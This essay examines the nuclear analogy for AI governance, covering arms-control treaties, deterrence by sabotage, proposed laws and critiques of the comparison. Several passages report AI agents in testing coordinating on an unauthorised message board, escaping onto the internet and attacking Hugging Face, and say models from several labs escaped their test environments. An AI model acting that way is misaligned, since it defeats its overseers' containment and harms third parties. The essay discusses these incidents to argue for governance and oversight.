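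*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would set a very low threshold for monitoring, covering any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, and would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ calculations. Sixteen H100s working at a realistic 40 per cent of their maximum speed would take about five years to reach that limit, so a hidden group of that size could not easily break the ban. But inspectors would have to watch many thousands of places that have nothing to do with superintelligence. The agreement would also restrict research on more efficient training, which is harder to detect than a data centre.

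### Treaties between two rivals

The United States and China could also copy the treaties that limited American and Soviet missiles. Amodei uses one of them, SALT, as a model for a speed limit on AI that improves itself. Each side verified SALT with its own satellites, which could count missile silos. A limit on AI would be harder to verify this way, because satellite photographs of a data centre don't show whether the AI inside is answering customers or designing a new version of itself.

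A speed limit would need something closer to the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, which Anthropic has also discussed. It banned land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, and the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed almost 2,700 of them in less than four years. American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk, and Soviet inspectors beside one in Utah, to check large vehicles leaving the gates. The equivalent for AI would be to station inspectors at the exits of factories that make advanced chips. They could count new chips before anyone could hide them, though millions have already left.

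The missile treaty ended in 2019, when the United States withdrew because Russia had developed a banned missile. American intelligence had detected the missile years earlier, so verification had worked in that sense, but the two governments had no way of settling the dispute that both would accept. An AI agreement would face the same difficulty and might leave much less time for diplomacy.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

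Hendrycks and colleagues offer Mutual Assured AI Malfunction as a strategy for a world in which such treaties fail. It is modeled on mutual assured destruction, the Cold War situation in which neither superpower could destroy the other without being destroyed in return. They think AI has already produced something similar, because a country that tries to dominate the world with superintelligence threatens its rivals whether it succeeds or loses control of the system. They expect rivals to sabotage any such project, and they expect that no government will try because every government can foresee the sabotage.

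A rival might start with spying, then quietly corrupt a training run, then launch an open cyberattack on a data centre's cooling or power supply. Missiles would be a last resort. They cite Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, as a precedent. They add that training often goes wrong for innocent reasons, which would help disguise an attack.

Their argument assumes that rivals would discover the project in time, be able to disable it, and be willing to take the risk, and that the country under attack would not respond with a wider war. It also assumes that the data centre would remain vulnerable, and their case for this is fairly convincing. They estimate that an underground data centre would take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one, and enemies could still reach it through hackers or insiders.

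The theory's name implies that sabotage is certain to succeed, but the chance may be well below that. Suppose a rival has an 80 per cent chance of noticing the project in time and a 70 per cent chance of stopping it if it does. The project then succeeds 44 per cent of the time. The theory assumes that success would bring permanent superiority, which gives the rival a reason to attack, but a government might well accept those odds for a prize that large. Repeated attacks would improve the saboteur's chances but also give the victim more reasons to retaliate.

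The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold objected in 2025 that superintelligence has an "observability problem", because an important advance in AI, unlike a missile launch, may look like ordinary research until it is too late. Hendrycks and his co-authors think spying is easier than this suggests, because a single unknown flaw in an iPhone or in Slack, a messaging program, would expose most companies' projects. They also want governments to use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections, perhaps by AI systems that report only whether a project breaks the rules. In a later reply to critics, Hendrycks and Adam Khoja called deterrence the best option available.

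Early nuclear history fits this theory poorly. From 1945 to 1949 the Soviet Union, a hostile rival, was building an atomic bomb, and the United States did not attack. Some generals and newspaper columnists supported an attack, and Bertrand Russell wanted the United States to threaten war. Zaidi and Dafoe attribute the restraint to a war-weary public, overconfidence in the American lead, poor knowledge of where the Soviet plants were, and the likelihood that the Soviet Union would respond by invading western Europe. The United States also had only 13 atomic bombs at the end of 1947.

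Computer attacks would be cheaper than a bombing campaign and easier to deny, so a government that refused to bomb a rival's laboratories might still hack them. But overconfidence and ignorance could prevent sabotage of an AI project, as they helped prevent an attack on the Soviet bomb project. Israel has bombed reactors in Iraq and Syria, and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in 2025, but the countries they attacked, unlike China, had no nuclear weapons with which to retaliate.

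Hendrycks and his co-authors recommend measures to keep the balance stable: agreed steps of escalation, data centres far from cities, and understandings that neither side will fortify its data centres. These understandings would work like the 1972 treaty on missile defence, which kept both superpowers vulnerable. The precautions are useful even if the deterrent is unreliable. But governments willing to negotiate all of them would already have much of the cooperation that the theory was meant to do without.

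### Amodei's aircraft and nuclear materials

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, his June 2026 essay, Amodei proposed to regulate today's AI models much as the Federal Aviation Administration regulates aircraft. Outside experts would test every model above a threshold of computing power for four dangers:

- cyberattacks
- biological weapons
- loss of control
- automated research that would speed up the other three

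The government could block a model that failed. Amodei did not say what stricter rules he would want if the most powerful systems came to resemble "weaponizable nuclear materials", or which test result would show they were needed. His one example of a worse danger is biology, where an attacker has a strong advantage over defenders.

Waiting for evidence makes sense if the dangers arrive gradually. Aircraft regulators learn from crashes, but the first serious misuse of a biological AI model could be far worse than a crash. The nuclear precedent is also more drastic than stricter licensing. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, the US government owned all fissile material, and private companies could not own it until 1964. If Congress followed this precedent for AI, Anthropic would no longer own its most powerful models.

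Amodei wants democracies to share chips and chip-making equipment among themselves and deny them to adversaries. Other countries could join as they met the group's standards. This resembles Atoms for Peace, which also offered technology in return for good behaviour but did not reliably prevent its military use. India made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test in a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Chips would be safer to share, because they soon become obsolete and a supplier could design them to stop working unless it regularly renewed permission.

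Hendrycks and his co-authors also support export controls, but they want to persuade China to guard its own chips against terrorists, as the United States once helped Russia secure its uranium. They also worry that extreme secrecy around American projects would make sabotage more likely. Amodei wants companies to defend their weights against the strongest attackers. The two positions conflict because the deterrent that Hendrycks and his co-authors propose depends on information that rivals get through spying that Amodei regards as theft.

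### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar drew on nuclear law more directly in the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, introduced on 23 September 2026. The bill would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal department wrote safety rules. Staff at OpenAI and Google DeepMind endorsed it, but the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reports that it has little chance of passing in a Republican Congress. The day before Sanders and Casar introduced the bill, Trump told the UN, "We will only encourage superintelligence", according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*.

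Under Sanders's bill to ban superintelligent AI, people who broke the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years. Sanders and Casar's summary of the bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, calls this "similar to existing penalties related to unlawfully developing nuclear weapons". Companies would face the "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026) explains as forced dissolution.

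The bill's maximum sentence would be shorter than the 25-year minimum that *Title 42* of the U.S. Code sets for breaking the ban on atomic weapons, an offence that can carry a life sentence. Elsewhere, the same law sets a limit of 20 years for various lesser offences committed to harm the United States or help a foreign country, which may be where the comparison came from.

The difference in what the two laws forbid matters more than the difference in years. The nuclear law punishes anyone who "knowingly" helps to develop or possess an atomic weapon (OpenJurist, *42 USC 2122*). People who build an atomic bomb know what it is, but an AI company may learn what a model can do only after training it, and experts may still disagree about whether it exceeds human ability.

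The sponsors' summary makes this harder by covering systems that merely match human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks". Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has the traits the bill would ban. The sponsors' press release, reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, uses a narrower definition, covering only systems that exceed human performance in most domains or are capable of destroying or disempowering humanity. A company could still argue over "most", but under a limit on computing power, it would at least know before training whether it was about to break the law.

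The bill directs the government to seek agreements that would stop superintelligence everywhere, and to use export controls in the meantime. American companies would have to stop before anyone could verify that China had done the same. Gromyko asked the United States to accept a similar sequence in 1946. The sponsors believe a superintelligence would be as dangerous to its owner as to everyone else. If so, stopping first is less risky because the country that does it gives up less.

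The new department would also supervise the destruction of any superintelligence it found. When South Africa dismantled its six atomic bombs, inspectors could compare the uranium it handed over with its production records. An official who watches a company delete a model has no comparable way to tell whether another copy exists.

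## Objections to the comparison and replies

Some critics reject the comparison between AI and nuclear weapons because of differences between the two. For example, inspectors may have to search for exact copies of an AI model, which they have never had to do for a bomb. Others object that the comparison benefits the people who make it, or that one historical episode proves very little.

### Differences between the bomb and AI

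In *Five Ways AI Is Not Like the Manhattan Project* (2019), the historian Martin and the philosopher of science Halina criticised calls for a similar crash programme to develop AI. They argued that the Manhattan Project succeeded because of unusual conditions, none of which they thought AI shared. Physicists had worked out the main principles before the project began, and the engineering problem was clear. Refugees from Europe had joined a new generation of American physicists, and the government could put them all to work on one goal. It spent 2 billion dollars, worth about 30 billion in 2019, and everyone involved feared what Hitler might do.

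Two objections to the comparison, about spending and fear, are now out of date. The largest technology companies each spend more than 30 billion dollars a year on data centres. Many people in AI are also afraid, though of the technology itself as well as their rivals.

Martin and Halina's point about principles applies more to making AI safe than to making it capable. Nobody has a theory of intelligence comparable to the physics of 1942, but companies have made models far more capable without one, largely by using more data and computing power. Nobody knows a similar method for making superintelligence safe. People who want a Manhattan Project for AI safety therefore still have to answer the objection, because money may not produce the missing ideas by any particular date.

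The physicists at the Trinity test also knew at once that they had succeeded. Experts still disagree about what would count as general intelligence in a machine, so a race to build it has no obvious finishing line.

Ownership is a bigger difference. The columnist Peggy Noonan, writing in Mint in October 2026, calls it the most crucial fact about the two efforts and thinks it makes them "polar opposites". The US government started and supervised the work on the bomb, while private companies developed AI without that supervision. Noonan slightly overstates the government's oversight in the 1940s, since Congress paid for the Manhattan Project knowing almost nothing about it, and Harry Truman learned the details only after he became president.

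Rebecca Gibbons, a political scientist, wrote about the same difference in War on the Rocks in September 2026. An American president can order a nuclear attack alone, and Gibbons sees a similar concentration of power in the chief executives who decide whether to release a dangerous model. But voters elect the president, Congress can impeach him, and officers can refuse an illegal order. The executives have no democratic mandate and answer to investors. Gibbons wants regulation that binds every company. The difference between the two cases supports her argument, because the companies lack the kinds of controls that apply to a president.

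Gibbons also compares how the owners of each technology safeguard it. The Pentagon uses the word "surety" for keeping nuclear weapons safe, secure and under control, but an AI company makes money by letting as many people as possible use its models. Even a model in testing can be hard to contain. In the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI was testing tens of thousands of agents, which set up an unauthorised message board, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and divided into teams before they found a way onto the internet. Gibbons thinks that if advanced models are as dangerous as some experts believe, they should have the same protection as nuclear weapons, but she questions whether that is possible.

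She discusses the Manhattan Project through Einstein, who late in life called signing the 1939 letter to Roosevelt his biggest regret. He had signed because of Germany, and told *Newsweek* in 1947 that he would have done nothing if he had known the Germans would fail to build a bomb. Officials who call for a new Manhattan Project seem to have only its speed in mind. Martin and Halina point out that the project was a clear success only if judged by whether it produced a weapon. It was much less successful at managing what followed, and they expect the same of AI, because the specialists who build a technology often have little influence over how others use it.

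A September 2026 article in *Foreign Affairs*, which Minval published in Russian, warned against treating nuclear governance as a template for AI. The differences it lists include AI's private development, its huge range of uses, and the difficulty of tracking its components. Digi24's *Bomba atomică nu este un model pentru guvernarea IA*, a Romanian account of the article, stresses that people can copy, transfer and adapt an AI model. The *Foreign Affairs* article's most distinctive point is that AI has had no Hiroshima to turn fear into political action. Models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta have escaped from their test environments, but these incidents did no large-scale damage and seem remote to most people.

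A disaster may help governments agree to limit a dangerous technology, but it is neither sufficient nor always necessary. The Baruch Plan failed even though it came after Hiroshima. In 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to put nuclear weapons in orbit, before either had done so. In 1972 they joined other countries in banning biological weapons, although no biological attack had ever destroyed a city. But that treaty had no inspectors, and the Soviet Union secretly broke it on an enormous scale. Without a disaster, governments may agree only to rules that are easy to break.

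Each of these differences rules out some conclusions about AI and leaves others intact.

| Difference | What no longer follows | What may still follow |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody has a theory of intelligence like the physics behind the bomb | A well-funded project can make superintelligence safe by a deadline | Money can make models more capable |
| No test of AI is as conclusive as Trinity | Everyone will know when the race is over | Companies will race anyway |
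| Companies own the leading models | The government alone decides how people use AI | Researchers have little say once someone more powerful wants the technology |
| Companies sell access to millions of people | Guards and locks can prevent misuse | A model too dangerous to sell needs similar protection |
| AI has had no Hiroshima | Public fear will soon force governments to act | Governments can agree on some limits before a disaster |

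Martin and Halina suggest a more mundane comparison, the electrical grid, which began piecemeal in the private sector amid arguments over who should control it and needed regulation before it could work on a large scale. They worry that comparing AI to the bomb encourages utopian and dystopian visions and leaves little room to discuss smaller changes. Horowitz and Kahn (2025), in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, similarly object that the nuclear framework distracts from practical rules for each sector. *Today's AI Threat*, from CISAC, a security research centre at Stanford, compares AI to nuclear winter, the long cold and hunger that could follow a nuclear war, instead of to the explosions. It warns that equating AI with a nuclear attack encourages the all-or-nothing thinking that made the arms race so dangerous.

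The grid is probably the better guide for a hospital deciding how to use AI, but it offers very little to someone deciding whether to release a model that could help make a biological weapon. The grid's builders never had to consider that a single release might be irreversible.

### The charge that the comparison is self-serving

Noonan also objects to the motives of AI's inventors. She thinks the public has let them see themselves as Oppenheimer when they are really Dr Frankenstein, who at least was not competing with a rival laboratory for "the fattest IPO". In the *Vanity Fair* interview, Mark Guiducci asked Sam Altman whether he would press a red button that paused every AI company. Altman replied that they would first need "things like antitrust exemptions", and Noonan concluded that he was a "lawyered-up billionaire" rather than a visionary. Her conclusion is slightly unfair, because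 American law restricts agreements between competitors, and a joint pause might well break it.

The economic historian Adam Tooze argues in *Against historic normalization* (2026) that people who are uncertain about the present look to history and usually come back with a story that ends reassuringly. They mention the Manhattan Project more often than Hiroshima. In a *Financial Times* column that autumn, Tooze criticised the White House for linking its Genesis Mission to the Manhattan Project, a link he thinks makes AI seem urgent, tragic and reassuring all at once.

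Tooze's main objection is economic. He describes today's dangerous technologies as products of "trillionaire greed, junk bonds and jerry-rigged financial engineering", and repeats a colleague's remark that winding down the Manhattan Project would not have crashed the stock market. This weakens the hopeful argument that AI companies could stop as easily as the project could have when Germany was beaten. The project was under financial pressure to continue too, since officials dreaded explaining 2 billion dollars of wasted money to Congress, but millions of people did not have their pensions invested in it.

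The contrast between dutiful physicists and greedy AI companies is weaker for the decades after 1945. In their 2023 article *No, AI is most certainly not the new Manhattan Project*, Kim and Lesher wrote that nuclear scientists had been "driven by a sense of duty and patriotic responsibility", and called AI "the Manhattan Project of greed". Yet Tooze cites a Brookings Institution estimate that the United States spent about 5.5 trillion dollars on nuclear arms between 1940 and 1996. Much of it went to private contractors, who tried hard to keep Washington alarmed. Kim and Lesher also think Edward Teller is a better match for AI executives than Oppenheimer. Teller's Project Plowshare promised peaceful benefits from hydrogen bombs, including a new harbour in Alaska.

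Christopher Nolan told WIRED in 2023 that he worried most about people attributing "godlike characteristics" to AI and so excusing themselves from blame, as Thiessen reported in *Christopher Nolan Reveals His Thoughts On The Dangers Of AI*. Rolling Stone UK's *Christopher Nolan warns that AI is reaching an ‘Oppenheimer moment’* quotes him making a similar complaint about people in his own business, who talk about algorithms but do not want to take responsibility for what they do.

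His warning applies to some uses of the bomb's history more than others. Altman's line that technology happens because it is possible does excuse its makers. But a bomb cannot decide to explode over a city, so comparing AI to one can also remind people that humans chose to build it and to use it. A technology's great power also doesn't have to reduce anyone's responsibility. Nuclear liability law, which Hatz lists among the models for AI, often requires a plant's operator to pay for accidents and carry insurance, although it also tends to limit the sum. Under a similar law, OpenAI would have to pay for what its agents did to Hugging Face and could not avoid liability by blaming the agents.

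### Cold War arms controllers

Benjamin Wilson, a historian of science at Harvard, gives this suspicion a more detailed historical basis in *Strange Stability*, his book about the scientists who advised the American government on arms control after the war. In Harvard Gazette's *Cold War arms-control pioneers perhaps weren’t peacemakers we thought they were* (2025), he says that they "wore a progressive face" but protected existing arrangements and closed off more radical change. According to Foyles' *Strange Stability*, he argues that "strategic stability" was a flexible metaphor that could justify almost any policy, but that the advisers always took it to require constant research and better weapons. Many of them worked for the Pentagon or for defence companies. Publishers Weekly's *Strange Stability* notes that the scientists who warned the public were also developing the weapons.

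Wilson's most striking case involves Hans Bethe, who had reassured his colleagues that the bomb would not ignite the atmosphere, and Richard Garwin, a designer of the first hydrogen bomb. In 1968 they published a famous article in *Scientific American* against a planned missile defence system. According to Wilson's account, as summarised in *Strange Stability* (Matias 2026), they first submitted a draft supporting the system, and the magazine's editors steered them towards opposing it. They were also earning money from weapons-makers at the time. Later scientists, unaware of this, treated them as models of independence.

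In a reply in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026), another nuclear historian accused Wilson's article about Bethe and Garwin of innuendo and of misusing or ignoring evidence, and likened it to "a litigator's brief". If the article is wrong about these two men, the general point about advisers' interests could still be true, but it would lose its best illustration.

Matias, a Cornell researcher who studies technology's effects on society, found many parallels with AI in Wilson's book. One is the claim that people need more research on dangerous systems to protect themselves from them. Wilson calls the Cold War version "development without deployment". Anthropic's decision to keep Mythos Preview from the public while developing further models fits that description quite well. Matias also suspects that "safety" and "alignment" may become as flexible in meaning as "stability", so that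 whoever defines them can steer policy.

An important difference is that Wilson's scientists hid their consulting work, whereas it is public knowledge that Dario Amodei runs Anthropic and owns part of it. Readers can allow for an interest they know about more easily than for a supposedly independent expert's undisclosed shares, so outside evaluators should have to declare any such connection.

But openly declared interests can also narrow a debate. Wilson argues that arms control pushed disarmament to the margins, and pacing could likewise marginalize proposals to ban superintelligence. It has not clearly done so yet, since some staff at OpenAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the Sanders and Casar bill. A test would be whether companies still support pacing if governments propose limits that would make them lose their lead.

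### Evidence of sincerity

A warning can be true even if the speaker has a financial interest in it, but it is weaker evidence if the speaker would have given it anyway. The best evidence of sincerity is therefore something an insincere person would have little reason to do. Jacob Coxon gave up shares when he resigned, and Anthropic lost its Pentagon contract by refusing to change its terms. But an act can look more expensive than it is. Anthropic's share price, for example, rose on the day it announced its six-week delay.

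Private statements are useful because the speaker has fewer people to impress. Noonan repeats a remark that two *New Yorker* writers reported from the autumn of 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed Altman. The company's chief scientist privately told a fellow director that Altman was the wrong person to have "his finger on the button". He used the nuclear image to warn a colleague, not to advertise OpenAI's products.

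This suggests real fear about who controls AI, but it does not show that anyone at OpenAI had reasoned from nuclear history, because people use the phrase about all sorts of power. Altman's record looks more opportunistic. Noonan observes that Altman once compared AI to nuclear power and worried about the devastation it could cause. By 2025 he was writing that "We'll all get better stuff", and he was on good terms with President Trump, who did not want to regulate AI. Altman may simply have changed his mind.

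Showing that the fear is sincere also doesn't answer the most interesting version of the charge. Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* (October 2026) argues that the technology companies promoted a myth of brilliant men who create things no one else can understand, and that they now seem to believe it themselves. If so, an employee could resign out of real terror and still be repeating the company's marketing. The physicists' example may have encouraged this by giving young engineers a flattering reason to expect the worst.

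The question should be settled with evidence that doesn't depend on the speaker. A stranger can accept that OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without admiring anyone at OpenAI, because Hugging Face has its own records of the attack. A personal estimate that AI has a 10 per cent chance of killing everyone is much harder to separate from the person who gives it, and the *Prospect* article reasonably criticises journalists for hardly questioning such numbers.

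### What one case can prove

Even if the comparison is apt and everyone who makes it is honest, the world has gone through the invention of nuclear weapons only once. When several causes operate together in a single case, nobody can tell how much each contributed. Hatz attributes versions of this worry to two of the best studies in the field. Toby Ord notes that history never shows what would have happened otherwise, and Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe describe their case as a sample of one.

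The absence of nuclear war is the most important example. In *AI Is the Most Dangerous Arms Race in History*, the historian Ferguson (2026) wants AI to have the kind of strategic doctrine and arms control that he thinks stabilised the Cold War. A paper on *international security* published by OpenAI also takes the early Cold War as the closest precedent, but acknowledges "harrowing close calls and a great degree of luck".

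The *Foreign Affairs* article describes several of those close calls, all from the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962. The United States planned to invade Cuba without knowing how many Soviet nuclear weapons were already there. A Soviet submarine came close to firing a nuclear torpedo at American ships. An American spy plane strayed into Soviet airspace, and fighters carrying nuclear weapons took off to protect it.

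The absence of nuclear war since 1945 is weak evidence that the risk was low. If the chance of nuclear war had been 1 per cent every year, the chance of reaching 2026 without one would still have been 44 per cent. At 0.1 per cent a year, it would have been 92 per cent, only about twice as high. Someone who initially thought the two rates equally plausible should still give the higher one a probability of about a third. A company that wants to copy Cold War deterrence for AI therefore cannot treat 81 years of survival as proof that deterrence worked.

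Hindsight also distorts the comparison, because people remember the alarms that turned out to be justified. In 1999 Carl Collins, a physicist in Texas, reported that he had used a dental X-ray machine to trigger a release of energy from a form of hafnium. The Pentagon funded research into a hafnium bomb, but other laboratories could not reproduce the effect. Szilard's idea of a chain reaction also lacked experimental support in 1934. AI researchers who feel that they have seen the future early compare themselves with Szilard rather than Collins, but a fair comparison would consider both. Today's evidence about AI is closer to Szilard's after 1939, since anyone can use the models and see them improve, though their improvement does not establish that superintelligence will be uncontrollable.

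### Choosing the episode to suit the policy

Nuclear history is also long enough that people can choose the part that supports their view. In *The AI panic needs some nuclear metaphors*, Kluth describes two images from the Cold War. In 1953, Oppenheimer likened the superpowers to two scorpions in a bottle, each able to kill the other only by risking its own life. Game theorists often paired this image with the prisoner's dilemma. The strategist Thomas Schelling imagined two enemies holding matches in a room full of petrol. Kluth compares this to Chicken, a game in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses.

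Which of these games is used as the model can reverse the advice. Racing is the better choice in a prisoner's dilemma played only once. In Chicken, a driver who is sure the other won't swerve should swerve, since losing is better than crashing. So the claim that China will never slow down is a reason for the United States to race if the game is a prisoner's dilemma, but to stop if it is Chicken. Neither game fits AI exactly. In Chicken, a crash requires both drivers to keep going, but if superintelligence is uncontrollable, one developer could cause the disaster alone.

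Nuclear history contains more than one case on some questions. About 30 countries have at least explored building nuclear weapons, and only nine have them. President Kennedy feared in 1963 that there might be 15 to 25 nuclear powers within a decade. People often credit the Non-Proliferation Treaty and its inspectors, but the *Foreign Affairs* article compares individual countries and finds several other causes. South Korea and Taiwan gave up their programmes under heavy American pressure. The cost deterred Sweden and Switzerland, and Argentina and Brazil changed course after they became democracies. India, Israel, North Korea and Pakistan were determined enough to build the bomb anyway.

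These countries' decisions are much better evidence than the single story of Los Alamos. They suggest that an AI treaty without pressure from powerful countries would mostly restrain countries that were not very determined anyway. The sample is still limited, because the countries all decided during the Cold War or just after it, and they influenced one another.

### Hatz's defence of the analogy

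Sophia Hatz's 2025 review is the fullest reply to people who think such problems make the comparison worthless. She searched academic databases and the web for English-language works on AI risk or governance that explicitly draw on the nuclear domain, and followed up their reference lists. She kept the 43 works that engaged properly with a nuclear case or theory and made recommendations for AI, and sorted them into four problem areas.

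| Problem area | An example from the review |
|---|---|
| Early development of a powerful technology | Physicists' attempts at secrecy |
| International security | A model in which more spending on safety can raise the risk, because developers then release immature systems sooner |
| International institutions and agreements | A version of the Non-Proliferation Treaty that shares AI's benefits more widely |
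| Safety regulation within a country | Rules that make developers prove that their risks are below a set limit |

Hatz concludes that the nuclear analogy can provide concepts, warnings and more policy options even where the two technologies are not very similar. She also considers it useful to learn that a successful nuclear policy would fail for AI. Most of the works she reviewed on an "IAEA for AI" stress how poorly the agency's methods would transfer, which answers critics who assume that anyone studying the precedent must want to copy it.

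Hatz's evidence for the analogy's usefulness is weaker than the number of works suggests. By design, her review includes only authors who thought nuclear history could teach something about AI and who made recommendations. An author who studied that history and found nothing useful would probably not have qualified. The review shows what people can do with the analogy, but not how often it misleads them or whether they would have had the same ideas without it. Hatz does not claim otherwise, and she warns that AI may change so quickly that a different part of nuclear history becomes the most relevant before researchers have finished studying the first.

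She also points out that early studies concentrated on the 1940s, while recent ones more often turn to later treaties and agencies. AI's leaders have also turned to these when discussing regulation, and Altman, as Digi24 notes, often refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency. But in the best-known comparisons, AI developers still liken themselves to physicists such as Szilard and Oppenheimer, not to inspectors or the engineers who fitted locks to the weapons.

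### Whether the defence covers developers' self-image

Hatz's reply concerns policy proposals, which are published and open to criticism. An AI developer who feels like a modern atomic scientist may never state the comparison as an argument. Hatz's three uses can still help judge when that self-image is reasonable.

Joseph Rotblat's example can show AI developers that a respected scientist can leave a project as exciting as the Manhattan Project, and they don't have to resemble him to learn this. Oppenheimer's life can also serve as a warning. WNYC's *Like it or not, we live in Oppenheimer's world* reports Nolan's observation that many AI researchers speak of the present in terms of Oppenheimer. They can use his story to ask what they are responsible for even though he worked for an army and they work for a company, but they still have to find the answer in their own situation.

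The defence fails when people draw their conclusions from the self-image. An employee may think, "Szilard was right to help start the work, so I am right to be here." That reasoning holds only if today's rivals resemble what Szilard knew of Germany in 1939 and the employee has a better chance of influencing the result than Szilard turned out to have. It therefore depends on the kind of close similarity that Hatz says her three uses do not require. The same is true of someone who assumes that history will remember their company as it remembers Los Alamos, and who tolerates more risk because the work seems important.

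A person's assumption that they resemble Szilard is also harder to correct than a policy proposal. If an inspection scheme won't detect copied weights, colleagues can point this out and its author can change the scheme. Telling a friend that they are not much like Szilard is more awkward, particularly in an office where everyone has read the same book.

A developer can make the assumption easier to examine by stating the reason for staying without mentioning Szilard. Colleagues can check the claim "I should stay because I persuaded the company to delay a dangerous release," and mentioning Szilard doesn't strengthen it. The claim "I should stay because people like me must be in the room" is much harder to check, and mentioning Szilard makes it sound better supported than it is.
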